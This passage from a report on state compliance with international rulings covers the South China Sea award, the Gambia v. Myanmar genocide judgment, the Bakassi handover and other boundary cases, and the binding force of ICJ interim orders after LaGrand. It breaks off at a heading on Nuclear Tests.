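None of this excuses the United States under international law, since it is responsible for Texas's actions just as Italy is responsible for those of its Constitutional Court. But the failure had a different cause from the one in *Nicaragua* and needed a different remedy. Foreign pressure on the White House could achieve little because the White House had already agreed to comply. A law giving ICJ judgments effect in domestic courts, passed before the dispute arose, would probably have been enough. The Bush administration's willingness to comply also had limits. It defended its memorandum in court, but neither Bush nor his successor, Barack Obama, persuaded Congress to pass the statute that would have settled the matter.

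### The South China Sea award

China claims most of the South China Sea, an area its maps enclosed with nine dashes at the time of the case. In 2012, after a standoff, it took control of Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs and rocks about 120 nautical miles from Luzon, the main Philippine island. The Philippines started proceedings under the Law of the Sea Convention on 22 January 2013. China rejected them within a month and never appeared, but in December 2014 it published a long paper arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The arbitrators treated this paper as a formal objection.

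China argued that the Annex VII tribunal lacked jurisdiction because the dispute was really about who owned the islands, which the Convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded in a 2006 declaration under Article 298. The tribunal avoided both subjects by asking what rights at sea a given rock or reef could generate, whoever owned it. It concluded that no feature in the Spratly Islands was large or habitable enough to generate an exclusive economic zone, so China could have no zone there that overlapped with the Philippine one, and there was no boundary to draw. The tribunal also declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, where Philippine marines live on a grounded ship, because that was a military activity.

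On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on most of its claims. China called the award null and void the same day and said it neither accepted nor recognised it. China has kept to that position ever since, though its conduct at sea has varied.

| What the tribunal found | What China has done since |
|---|---|
| China has no historic rights to resources inside the nine-dash line beyond what the Convention gives it | Continues to assert historic rights; published an official map with ten dashes in 2023 |
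| Mischief Reef lies in the Philippine exclusive economic zone, and China built on it unlawfully | Keeps an airfield and a military base there |
| China unlawfully blocked Filipino fishermen from their traditional fishing at Scarborough Shoal | Let them return in October 2016; later drove boats away with water cannon and floating barriers; drew baselines around the shoal in November 2024 and declared a nature reserve there in September 2025 |
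| China caused severe harm to coral reefs by building islands and by tolerating the harvest of giant clams | Had finished most of its large-scale building in the Spratlys by 2017; Chinese clam boats returned in 2018 |
| Chinese government ships created a serious risk of collision | Continued close manoeuvres; two Chinese ships collided in August 2025 while chasing a Philippine vessel |

China moved most clearly towards the award at Scarborough Shoal in 2016, after a visit to Beijing by the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, who had promised to set the ruling aside in return for better relations and investment. China did part of what the award required while the Philippines was not insisting on it. This counts as compliance in the sense that China's conduct matched the ruling, but China presented it as a favour that it could therefore withdraw, and did so after relations worsened under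 Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

In 2019 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington research project that tracks the dispute by satellite, judged that China was complying with only two of eleven parts of the award. Compliance has since worsened at Scarborough Shoal. At Second Thomas Shoal, Chinese crews repeatedly rammed Philippine supply boats and hit them with water cannon, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in one clash in June 2024. The next month the two governments agreed on a provisional arrangement for supplying the marines, and several deliveries followed without violence. The arrangement owes more to fear of a war that could draw in the United States, which has a defence treaty with the Philippines, than to the award, which did not cover the standoff.

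The award has had more effect on what other governments say. The United States, which has never joined the Convention, formally endorsed the award's main findings in 2020, and Australia, Japan and several European states have also called it binding. The Philippines wrote the award into its own maritime law in 2024. Chinese officials have increasingly based their claims on groups of islands treated as single units, and not only on the dashed line. Some lawyers see this as a quiet retreat from the dashed-line argument, which the tribunal rejected. It may be, but the new argument covers much the same water and also conflicts with the award, because the tribunal ruled out treating the Spratlys as a unit.

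### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State, home to the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority to whom the country denies citizenship. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. On 11 November 2019 The Gambia, a small West African state with no direct stake, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states.

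On 23 January 2020 the Court unanimously ordered Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts, restrain its armed forces, preserve evidence, and report regularly on the steps it had taken. According to Garay and colleagues, the government issued presidential directives meant to carry out the order, but attacks on the Rohingya continued.

After the military coup of February 2021, the generals took over Myanmar's defence in The Gambia's genocide case from the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi, who had argued it in The Hague herself. In July 2022 the Court rejected Myanmar's objections to its jurisdiction by fifteen votes to one, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. Unlike Iran in 1980 or the United States in 1986, Myanmar argued its case to the end. A minister led its delegation,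 according to the list of representatives in the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). The list also includes Paul Reichler, counsel for The Gambia, who had represented Nicaragua four decades earlier.

#### What the Court found

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ for the first time held a state, Myanmar, responsible for committing genocide. In the Bosnian case of 2007 it had found Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide based on the judgment and the joint dissent, the judges found by nine to six that Myanmar had committed genocide and by the same margin that it had failed to prevent it. They found by eleven to four that it had failed to punish those responsible, and by fourteen to one that it had not passed the laws the Genocide Convention requires. By fourteen to one they rejected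 the claim that Myanmar had publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. The Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead and found that the army and its helpers had wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages.

The nine judges in the majority and the six dissenters disagreed mainly about intent. Mass killing is genocide only if the killers mean to destroy a group, in whole or in part. Without an explicit order or plan, the Court infers this intent only if it is the "only reasonable inference" from the facts. Mark Kersten explains this test in *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (Justice in Conflict, 2026). The majority thought that counter-insurgency could not explain the killing of infants and the widespread sexual violence, and that a state may fight rebels and intend genocide at the same time. The dissenters accepted that the army had committed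 grave abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment were also reasonable explanations.

The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) reports in *ICJ* that the Court also found Myanmar had breached its duty to preserve evidence under the 2020 interim order.

#### What Myanmar must do

Besides declaring Myanmar guilty, the Court ordered it to pass the missing legislation, investigate everyone reasonably suspected of genocidal acts, and prosecute them where the evidence warrants it. Myanmar must also guarantee that the crimes will not happen again, let displaced Rohingya return safely and voluntarily, reunite families, and restore or replace property. Where this does not repair the harm, it must pay compensation. IIMM adds that the Court will decide the amount in a later phase, and that Myanmar has two years to report on the steps it has taken and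 the compensation it proposes.

Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig note in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL:Talk!, that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that had suffered no injury itself. The Gambia claimed it on behalf of the victims. The Court also usually presumes that a state will not repeat conduct the judges have declared unlawful, so it sees no need for guarantees. Hofbauer and Janig find no such presumption in this judgment, in which the Court cites Myanmar's continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and its persistent denial that any harm had occurred.

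The judges refused The Gambia's most far-reaching request, an order that Myanmar grant citizenship to all Rohingya. Refugees who return without citizenship would have the same legal status that had made them vulnerable, unless the general orders against discrimination lead Myanmar to change it.

#### Myanmar's answer

Myanmar's government first called the decision unfair and pointed to the six dissenting judges. On 25 November President Min Aung Hlaing told his cabinet that Myanmar would behave as a responsible country should, but would refuse any demands it found "inappropriate", according to Reuters' *Myanmar Says It Will Not Fully Comply With ICJ Genocide Orders* (2026). He did not say which demands he meant. He also called the case a "one-sided accusation", according to Associated Press' *Myanmar vows to defy 'inappropriate' measures in Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026), which says Myanmar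 is unlikely to meet any of the Court's demands.

Min Aung Hlaing has a personal reason to refuse. He commanded the armed forces in 2017, so an honest investigation of the operations would have to begin with him. Senegal's case shows how much this can matter, because the accused there was a foreigner and not the country's own leader. In 2012 the Court ordered Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad. Senegal and the African Union set up a special court, which convicted him in 2016. That case, like Myanmar's, rested on a duty owed to all parties to a treaty. Garay and colleagues predict that losing states will be more likely to reject judgments in cases of this type. Myanmar's first response supports the prediction, but Senegal complied.

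The order on returns faces a further obstacle. In December 2024 the Arakan Army, a rebel force itself accused of abuses against the Rohingya, captured the military's last posts on the border with Bangladesh. As long as the rebels hold that area, even a willing government could not bring the refugees home without the rebels' cooperation.

It is too early to tell whether Myanmar will comply. It says it rejects the ruling, but it has also promised to carry out part of what the Court ordered, without specifying which part. The report on restitution is not due until November 2028. The duty to investigate applies immediately, so Myanmar's response to it will be an earlier test of the promise.

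Velez's *Myanmar* (2026) reports that the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation unconnected with the Court, has already called on states to consider Article 94(2) if Myanmar does not comply. Under that provision The Gambia could ask the Security Council to act. The prospects are poor, since China and Russia have close relations with Min Aung Hlaing's government and can veto any measure against it. AFP's *US warns against 'politicization' of ICJ, studying Myanmar ruling* (2026) reports that the State Department said it was studying the decision and warned against politicising the Court, even though the United States had concluded in 2022 that Myanmar had committed genocide.

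### Could every state enforce a judgment?

If the Council will not act and the winning state is weak, someone else would have to enforce the ruling. Garay and colleagues propose that all states may respond to defiance with countermeasures. Their proposal combines two claims, and one can accept the first without the second. The first is that the Court can authoritatively identify duties that a state owes to everyone, such as the duty not to commit genocide, which it owes to every party to the Genocide Convention. The second, bolder claim is that the duty to carry out the Court's decisions is always owed to everyone, whatever the case was about.

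Which claim one accepts can determine whether other states may answer a refusal with countermeasures. The first claim is enough in Myanmar's case, and the Court's willingness to order reparation for an uninjured state strengthens it. It would also cover much of *Nicaragua*, because the ban on aggression protects all states. *Avena* concerned rights that the United States owed to Mexico, so Brazil or Sweden could have imposed countermeasures only under the second claim. The South China Sea award falls outside the proposal because it did not come from the ICJ, though one could extend the same reasoning to it.

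Garay and colleagues have in mind peaceful measures: trade sanctions, frozen assets and suspended aid. States could also act together through the General Assembly by blocking the election of the defiant state's candidates to the Court, denying that state some of the benefits of UN membership or, at the extreme, suspending it. As a precedent, Garay and colleagues cite South Africa, which the Assembly excluded from its sessions in 1974 over apartheid. Many governments thought the exclusion legally invalid but symbolically important. South Africa regained its seat twenty years later, after apartheid had ended.

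One objection to countermeasures by uninjured states is that the UN Charter gives enforcement to the Security Council, which the US Supreme Court in *Medellín* called the "sole remedy" for non-compliance. Garay and colleagues reply that Article 94(2) allows the winning state to go to the Council but does not bar others from acting. International law already lets the winning state take countermeasures, so the Council cannot be the only permitted enforcer. They also argue that Article 59 of the Court's Statute, under which a judgment binds only the parties, settles who has the duty to comply but not to whom it is owed. Both readings are possible, but they do not by themselves show that uninjured states may use countermeasures. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, deliberately left that question open in 2001.

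States might also use the Court's judgments as a pretext for economic attacks on their rivals. The proposal would allow states to act but not require them to. They would have to wait for a judgment, and their measures would have to be non-violent, aimed at compliance and proportionate when added together. But each government would still decide for itself whether the losing state had complied. Garay and colleagues answer that the most important cases are clear-cut. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is, but researchers' disagreements over Japan's whaling and Libya's withdrawal suggest that many other cases are not. Under this proposal, a state that considered the Antarctic whaling programme Japan began after the judgment a disguised continuation of JARPA II could have imposed sanctions on Japan in 2016, while another state could have treated those sanctions as illegal.

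The most serious difficulty is whether states have enough power to enforce a judgment. Garay and colleagues argue that weak states could pool their strength, and that uneven enforcement is better than none. But they also reassure critics that a single act of defiance does the Court only mild harm, so uninjured states could respond only with mild measures. Such measures are unlikely to move a government that has rejected a judgment over a war or its own survival. A grave underlying breach, such as genocide, would justify stronger measures, but some states must still be willing to accept the consequences of taking them. In November 1986, 94 states voted to tell the United States to comply with the *Nicaragua* judgment. Very few of them would have restricted trade with it to enforce the judgment, even if they had been certain the law allowed it.

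Myanmar would be an easier target for sanctions, because its economy is small and many of the governments that support the judgment have no close ties to its army. But several Western governments had already sanctioned its generals years before the ruling, and this did not bring about the return of the Rohingya. A legal right to impose more sanctions would matter mainly if it persuaded Myanmar's neighbours and main trading partners, especially China and Thailand, to join in.

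## How are boundary judgments put into effect on the ground?

Many states that lose a boundary case are willing to comply, or at least undecided, and need practical help more than pressure. After the ICJ awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon in 2002, Nigeria at first balked, then handed it over in stages with the help of the United Nations and four Western governments. Colombia and Kenya rejected the Court's rulings on their sea boundaries, and nobody set up a similar arrangement to carry them out.

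### From a line in a judgment to a border

The ICJ usually defines a land boundary using old treaties, maps and coordinates. Surveyors then have to locate it on the ground, where a river may have shifted since the treaty or a village may have grown across the line. The two governments must agree on a final map and set pillars along the border, a process called demarcation. If the losing state has soldiers, police and schools on the other side of the line, it has to withdraw them, and the winning state has to be ready to take over. The residents usually stay, though they may become foreigners in their own homes. If they fear for their land or fishing rights, they can make a handover politically very difficult.

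A sea boundary doesn't need pillars, but the losing state has to change its naval patrols, fishing permits and oil licences. It can also violate the judgment through individual patrols, without occupying anything.

Even so, boundary cases account for much of the ICJ's good record, and Mitchell and Hensel found compliance in all 16 land cases on their list. One reason is that the loser has few ways to violate the judgment once it has withdrawn and the boundary pillars are in place. A settled border also has some value for the loser, since oil companies are reluctant to drill where two states claim the seabed. And a president who could never give away land in negotiations can blame the judges for its loss.

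The states that go to court over land are also an unusual group. The ICJ decided 12 of those 16 cases, and in eight of them the two states had signed a special agreement to submit the dispute jointly. A ninth, between Honduras and Nicaragua, followed a separate agreement to go to court. Governments that do this have often already decided that they would rather lose the land than continue the quarrel. In the other three cases, Thailand, Bahrain and Nigeria contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost on that point, and by Mitchell and Hensel's count complied anyway. This fits Llamzon's finding that how a case reached the Court is only weakly related to compliance, though three cases are a small sample.

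### Bakassi: from rejection to handover

Bakassi is a low-lying peninsula of mangroves and creeks in the Gulf of Guinea. Most of its inhabitants were Nigerian fishing families. Nigerian troops moved in around the end of 1993, and Cameroon sued in March 1994, less than four weeks after it had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. Cameroon soon widened the case to the whole border, as far north as Lake Chad. Nigeria objected that Cameroon had taken it by surprise, but the Court rejected the objection in 1998. Meanwhile, after heavy fighting in February 1996, the Court ordered both armies, as an interim measure, to keep a ceasefire and return to their earlier positions, but the clashes continued while the case was pending.

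In its judgment of 10 October 2002, the Court awarded Bakassi to Cameroon by thirteen votes to three. It relied on a 1913 treaty in which Britain, then the colonial power in Nigeria, had placed the peninsula on the German side of the border. Nigeria had argued that Britain could not give Bakassi away because it belonged to the kings and chiefs of Old Calabar, who had accepted British protection but not British ownership. The Court ordered each state to withdraw "expeditiously and without condition" from any areas it held on the other's side of the boundary. It also recorded Cameroon's promise to protect the Nigerians living there. Nigeria did better on the maritime boundary, where the judges largely followed the method it had argued for, and it kept its main offshore oil fields.

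A month before the judgment, the presidents of both countries met UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan near Paris and promised him that they would respect it. Two weeks after the judgment, the Nigerian government rejected important parts of it. It pointed out that Nigeria's constitution lists Bakassi as a local government area, accused judges from former colonial powers of bias, and kept its troops in place.

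#### The Mixed Commission

Annan brought the presidents together again in Geneva on 15 November 2002, and they set up the Cameroon-Nigeria Mixed Commission. A UN official chairs it, and each state sends a delegation. The commission cannot overrule either government. In its early years, it helped mainly by dividing a contentious dispute into smaller questions and starting with the easier ones. Nigeria left villages around Lake Chad in December 2003, and the two states completed withdrawals along the land border in July 2004. Observers visited the affected areas to see how the new authorities were treating residents. By the time the two states turned to Bakassi, each government had some evidence that the other kept its word.

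The commission could not secure Nigeria's withdrawal from Bakassi. Nigeria missed a deadline of 15 September 2004, citing technical difficulties, and the withdrawal stalled for almost two years.

#### The Greentree Agreement

Annan broke the deadlock at the Greentree estate near New York, where the two presidents signed an agreement on 12 June 2006. Nigeria recognised Cameroon's sovereignty and promised to withdraw its troops within 60 days, extendable by up to 30 days. Britain, France, Germany and the United States signed as witnesses, alongside the United Nations. The witnesses sat on a follow-up committee that monitored the agreement and could settle disputes about it, but they did not promise to use force or sanctions if either side defaulted. Still, a Nigerian government that broke its promise would now embarrass itself in front of four important partners as well as Cameroon.

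The handover took place in three stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2006 | Nigerian troops had left, but Nigerian officials and police stayed in one part of the peninsula |
| 14 August 2008 | Nigeria handed over that part too, and a five-year transitional regime began there |
| 14 August 2013 | The transitional regime ended, and Cameroon could apply its laws in full |

The agreement barred Cameroon from forcing Nigerians in Bakassi to leave or change their nationality. During the transitional regime, Cameroon also had to allow Nigerian civil authorities access to them, and could not apply its customs and immigration laws to residents returning directly from Nigeria. The delay did Cameroon little harm, because nobody still disputed its title. It gave residents time to decide whether to stay and Nigerian politicians a concession to point to after the loss.

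The arrangement survived considerable resistance. In November 2007 gunmen killed 21 Cameroonian soldiers in Bakassi, and the Nigerian Senate declared the handover invalid because parliament had not approved it. A Nigerian court tried to stop the second stage in 2008. President Umaru Yar'Adua, who had not signed the agreement, went ahead, although his government moved the ceremony to Calabar, in Nigeria, for security reasons. In 2012 Nigerian legislators demanded that the government ask the ICJ to revise the judgment before the ten-year limit on such requests expired. The government declined after its lawyers found no new fact to justify one.

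The residents fared worse than the agreement promised. Thousands moved to Nigeria, where many complained for years about poor housing and lost fishing grounds. In 2017 Nigerian officials accused Cameroonian police of killing dozens of Nigerians in a dispute over a fishing tax. Cameroon denied the accusation. Outside governments could easily see whether Nigeria had lowered its flag, but they had much more trouble checking how tax collectors behaved in remote creeks.

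#### The pillars

Demarcation has taken far longer. Cameroon and Nigeria share a border of about 2,100 kilometres, according to the American broadcaster VOA, and parts of it run through mountains or areas where armed groups operate. In January 2017 gunmen killed five members of a survey party, and that April the two states agreed on a security protocol under which their forces protect the teams. Work can go quickly when the teams have access. In *CNMC Demarcation Process Continues Despite Security Concerns*, the UN Office for West Africa and the Sahel (UNOWAS), whose head chairs the commission, counted 136 new pillars in little more than a month.

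In 2024 Cameroon and Nigeria still disagreed about three places. Mimi Mefo Info, a Cameroonian news site, identified the areas under discussion as the villages of Rhumsiki and Kotcha and a point called Terminal 8. The two states could have asked the ICJ to interpret its judgment, but they told their technical experts to go back to the judgment and the maps and find a pragmatic solution, according to UNOWAS's *Communiqué adopted at the sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Cameroon-Nigeria Mixed Commission* (2024). The last phase of pillar building could not begin until the experts found a solution. The communiqué also appealed for money for people affected by the new border and urged the two states to finish an agreement on sharing oil and gas that straddles the sea boundary.

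The target date, then the end of 2025, has since moved to the end of 2027, according to UNOWAS's *Cameroon and Nigeria join forces to finalize their common border*. In September 2026 the head of Nigeria's boundary commission said the work was nearing completion, according to The Nigerian Observer's *24 years after ICJ ruling, Nigeria-Cameroon border demarcation nears completion* (2026). Neither government disputes the judgment any longer, so the delay is late compliance rather than refusal. The two armies that once fought over Bakassi now cooperate, and in June 2026 their governments signed a defence agreement that covers the southern border, according to Premium Times' *Nigeria, Cameroon sign MoU on security* (2026).

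The UN pays for the commission's support team from its regular budget, and the Security Council took note of this arrangement again in January 2025 (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 7 January 2025 from the President of the Security Council*, 2025). The arrangement has probably mattered more than one would expect from the sums involved, because a commission that depended on voluntary contributions might not have lasted more than two decades, especially once the danger of war had passed and donors had lost interest.

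### Aouzou: a withdrawal in weeks

Libya left the Aouzou Strip far more quickly. It had fought Chad over the strip in the 1980s and lost most of the battles, but still held it. In 1989 the two states agreed to take the dispute to the ICJ if they could not settle it within a year. The Court ruled for Chad on 3 February 1994 by sixteen votes to one, relying on a 1955 treaty between France and Libya.

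On 4 April Libya and Chad agreed that Libyan troops would leave between 15 April and 30 May. On 4 May the Security Council created an observer group to monitor the withdrawal. The group had nine military observers and six civilian staff, and cost less than $70,000. The Council had to exempt the group's flights from the air embargo it had imposed on Libya over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. On 30 May the two governments signed a declaration that the withdrawal was complete, and the UN observers countersigned it.

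Libya had promised to leave a month before the Council created the mission, so the observers' presence cannot explain its decision. The observers did make the decision easier to carry out, because Chad did not have to take Libya's word and Libya, under sanctions and widely distrusted, could prove that it had left. Later reports of Libyan activity in the area troubled Paulson, but the observers could not check them because their mandate covered only the withdrawal and ended in June.

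### Colombia and Kenya: refusal at sea

Nicaragua sued Colombia in 2001 over islands and waters in the Caribbean. In November 2012 the Court awarded all the disputed islands to Colombia, but gave Nicaragua a large area of sea around them, including waters where Colombian islanders had fished for generations. Two small Colombian features became enclaves in Nicaraguan waters. President Juan Manuel Santos rejected the new boundary, and within days Colombia gave notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, the regional treaty that had given the Court jurisdiction.

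Colombia's constitution allows changes to its borders only by treaty, and in 2014 its Constitutional Court held that the government could not apply the ICJ's line without one. No such treaty is publicly known. Colombia also declared a wide zone around its islands that reached into Nicaragua's waters, and its navy kept interfering with Nicaraguan fishing boats. Nicaragua sued again one day before Colombia's exit from the Pact took effect, which led to the 2022 order to stop the interference. In 2023 Colombia won a separate case over Nicaragua's claim to seabed even closer to the Colombian mainland, which removed one of Colombia's fears but did not return the waters it had lost in 2012.

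Kenya went further in rejecting the process. Somalia sued it in 2014 over a triangle of sea with possible oil and gas deposits. After losing its objections to jurisdiction, Kenya boycotted the final hearings in March 2021. It withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction that September, less than three weeks before the judgment. On 12 October 2021 the Court drew a line that gave Somalia most of the disputed area, though it shifted the line somewhat in Kenya's favour. President Uhuru Kenyatta rejected the decision in full. Kenya is not known to have accepted it since, but the two countries have not fought over it.

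Neither case involved troops to withdraw or land to transfer. The losing state only had to stop doing certain things, and it had no deadline for showing that it had stopped. An observer mission like the one in Aouzou would have been of little use there. A joint commission on fishing rights might have helped Colombia more, since the islanders' livelihoods were one of its main grievances. In 2022 the Court encouraged the two states to negotiate on this issue.

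### Preah Vihear: compliance without peace

In 1962 the Court held that the temple of Preah Vihear, on a cliff at the border between Cambodia and Thailand, belonged to Cambodia. It ordered Thailand to withdraw its forces from the temple and its "vicinity", but did not say exactly how far the vicinity extended. Thailand protested but left within weeks, then put up a fence close to the temple, along the line it considered sufficient to comply.

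The dispute stayed quiet until 2008, when UNESCO listed the temple as a World Heritage Site. Deadly clashes followed, and in 2011 Cambodia asked the Court to interpret its old judgment. That July the judges told both armies, in an interim order, to leave a demilitarised zone around the temple and to admit observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The armies replaced their soldiers with police a year later, but the observers never took up their posts. In November 2013 the Court unanimously held that Cambodia owned the whole promontory on which the temple stands. It declined to decide who owned a neighbouring hill or where the rest of the border ran.

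Those gaps led to deadly fighting in 2025. A Cambodian soldier died in a clash in May, and in June Cambodia asked the ICJ to take up four other disputed areas. The Court could not act, because Thailand's general acceptance of its jurisdiction had lapsed in 1960 and Thailand refused to give new consent. Five days of fighting in July killed dozens of people and displaced about 300,000. Malaysia, with pressure from the United States, brokered a ceasefire, but it collapsed, and a second round of fighting in December lasted nearly three weeks. The two governments signed another ceasefire on 27 December 2025, which left the border unsettled.

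Most studies count Thailand's behaviour after 1962 as compliance, and Thailand did withdraw from the temple. But the judgment covered only one site on a border of about 800 kilometres. Cameroon and Nigeria avoided this problem partly because Cameroon had asked the judges to define the whole border, so the Mixed Commission had at least a starting point for every stretch.

### Guyana v. Venezuela: waiting for a judgment

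Venezuela claims the Essequibo region, which covers about 160,000 square kilometres and makes up most of Guyana's territory. Guyana controls almost all of it. An arbitral tribunal awarded nearly all of the region to British Guiana in 1899. Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* that Venezuela accepted the demarcated line in 1905 and first declared the award void in 1962. A 1966 agreement allowed the UN Secretary-General to choose a way of settling the dispute if talks failed. António Guterres chose the ICJ in 2018, and in 2020 the court ruled that this gave it jurisdiction. Venezuela maintains that the agreement calls for a negotiated solution. Large oil discoveries off the coast since 2015 have given both countries more to gain or lose, and World Oil's *Offshore oil dispute drives Venezuela-Guyana case at International Court*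 (2026) describes the fields ExxonMobil is developing as central to the conflict.

Venezuela defied the purpose of two interim orders but did not take the most serious step, seizing any of the Essequibo region. On 1 December 2023, two days before a Venezuelan referendum on annexing the region, the Court ordered Venezuela not to change the situation on the ground. Venezuela held the vote and later passed a law creating a new state of "Guayana Esequiba". On 1 May 2025 the Court ordered it not to hold elections in the region. Venezuela elected a governor for the region that month anyway, with polling stations only on its own side of the border.

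The Court held the final hearings in May 2026 and is now deliberating, according to CiudadCCS's *Guyana rechaza dialogar con Venezuela sobre el Esequibo*. It has announced no date for its judgment (Silva, 2026, *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court*), though La Verdad's *Guyana descarta diálogo con Venezuela para resolver la disputa por el Esequibo* (2026) mentions the first quarter of 2027. Guyana has promised to abide by the result (Jamaica Observer, 2026, *Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo*). President Delcy Rodríguez has declared that Venezuela will recognise neither the Court nor any decision it makes on the territory (De La Cruz, 2026, *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba and disowns interference*, Venezuelan state radio).

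If the judges uphold the 1899 award, Venezuela will have very little land to give up, because Guyana already holds nearly all the disputed territory. The exception is Ankoko, a small river island that Venezuela has occupied since 1966 and where it keeps a military post. The 1899 line gives the eastern half to Guyana, which has asked the Court to order Venezuela to withdraw from it. If the Court does so, the island will be the clearest test of compliance. Elsewhere, Venezuela could publicly reject the judgment but leave the border as it is, and researchers would have to decide whether that counts as defiance.

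### What separates the successes from the refusals?

| Dispute | How the case reached the Court | Outside help after the judgment | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya/Chad | Joint agreement | Brief UN observer mission | Territory transferred in 1994 |
| Cameroon v. Nigeria | Nigeria objected | UN-chaired commission and four witness states | Bakassi transferred; demarcation unfinished |
| Cambodia v. Thailand | Thailand objected | None in 1962; planned ASEAN observers never deployed after 2011 | Temple transferred; rest of the border in dispute |
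| Nicaragua v. Colombia | Colombia objected | None | No known treaty applying the line |
| Somalia v. Kenya | Kenya objected | None | Kenya not known to have accepted the line |
| Guyana v. Venezuela | Venezuela objected | No judgment yet | Venezuela rejects any ruling in advance |

Prior agreement to go to court could explain why Libya complied, but not why Nigeria did and Kenya did not, since both had contested the Court's jurisdiction. Low stakes help explain some of the easy cases. France lost a group of reefs and islets in the English Channel to Britain in 1953 and accepted the ruling without trouble. Bakassi was a bigger loss because it had fishing grounds, possible oil and tens of thousands of Nigerian residents, although Nigeria would have found it harder to give up its main oil fields as well.

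Outside guarantors and verification match the pattern better, but states choose whether to accept them. Nobody could have forced Nigeria to join the Mixed Commission, and a government determined to keep Bakassi would have refused. Accepting such arrangements may therefore be partly a sign that a state is already willing to comply, rather than the cause of its compliance. Nigeria's president also had reason to value the good opinion of Western governments. In October 2005 the country's creditors, including all four Greentree witnesses, agreed to cancel $18 billion of its debt, although no public evidence shows that they made Bakassi a condition.

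The sequence of events still suggests that the arrangements for carrying out the judgment had some effect of their own. Nigeria had promised to respect the judgment, then rejected it and missed a deadline. It withdrew its troops two months after signing a detailed agreement before witnesses. The dates and duties in that agreement also bound two later presidents who might have preferred to reopen the question.

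States can also carry out a judgment without a UN commission or outside witnesses, as Peru and Chile did. Peru sued Chile over their sea boundary in 2008, and the Court gave Peru part of the disputed waters in January 2014. The two governments agreed on the exact coordinates within two months. Both presidents had publicly promised to carry out the judgment whatever the result. Kenya, however, had withdrawn from the proceedings before its judgment, and Venezuela has already announced that it will ignore the judgment in its own case. A government's statements before a judgment seem to predict its response fairly well, but Nigeria had promised to comply and withdrew only after four years of diplomacy.

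## Did compliance improve once the ICJ's interim orders were declared binding?

Compliance with the ICJ's interim orders seems to have risen from about one case in eleven before 2001, when the Court declared them binding, to about half afterward. Some of the rise probably comes from differences in how researchers counted and from a change in the kinds of cases. States disobeyed orders that affected a war or a major security interest about as often as before.

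The 2001 decision is the closest thing to a test of whether binding force changes what states do. The Court issued the same kind of order under the same article of its Statute before and after the decision, and nobody gained a new power to enforce the orders. If binding force alone makes governments more likely to comply, compliance should have risen after 2001. However, the Court held that its orders had always been binding, so the decision changed only whether governments could plausibly deny it.

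### LaGrand

Two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, killed a bank manager in Arizona in 1982 and were sentenced to death. The authorities did not tell them in time that they could contact their consulate. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. Germany sued the United States on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed. The next day, without holding a hearing, the Court told the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to keep him alive until it had decided the case.

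The State Department forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment. The US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding, the justices declined to intervene, and Arizona executed Walter LaGrand that day. A year earlier, Virginia had executed Ángel Breard, a Paraguayan, five days after the ICJ asked for a delay.

Germany continued its case, and the Court gave judgment on 27 June 2001. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, write that scholars had long argued over the soft English wording of Article 41 of the Statute and its mismatch with the French text. In English the measures "ought to be taken", but in French they "doivent être prises", which is closer to "must be taken". Both versions are equally authentic, so the Court looked for the meaning that best served the Statute's purpose, which is to let the judges settle disputes by binding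 decisions. Article 41 protects the parties' rights until that decision. If a state could lawfully destroy those rights in the meantime, for example by executing the man the case was about, the final judgment would be worthless. The Court therefore concluded that its interim orders are binding.

The judges also considered that the drafters of the original Statute had preferred "indicate" to "order" in 1920 because the Court would have no means of carrying out its decisions. They reasoned that an order can be binding even if the Court cannot enforce it. By thirteen votes to two, the Court found that the United States had breached the order, which had required it to do more than forward a letter, though not to succeed in saving LaGrand.

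### The record before 2001

Reviewing Schulte's book in *Constanze Schulte, Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, Jodoin (2005) reports that Schulte found compliance with interim orders in only one of the eleven cases she examined. Besides comparing each state's conduct with the wording of the order, Schulte considered the origins of the dispute, the relations between the parties and how the case had reached the Court. She separated open defiance from disputes about the facts and from cases in which a state denied that the order was binding.

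Schulte attributes the poor record to problems that the LaGrand judgment did not remove, which gives some reason to doubt that declaring the orders binding would improve compliance much. One state had usually started the case against the other's will, often during a political crisis, and nobody expected the Security Council to act. The Court issued its orders quickly, with brief reasons, before establishing that it had jurisdiction. The wording was often vague, and a state that obeyed and later won could not be sure of recovering its losses.

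#### Nuclear Tests

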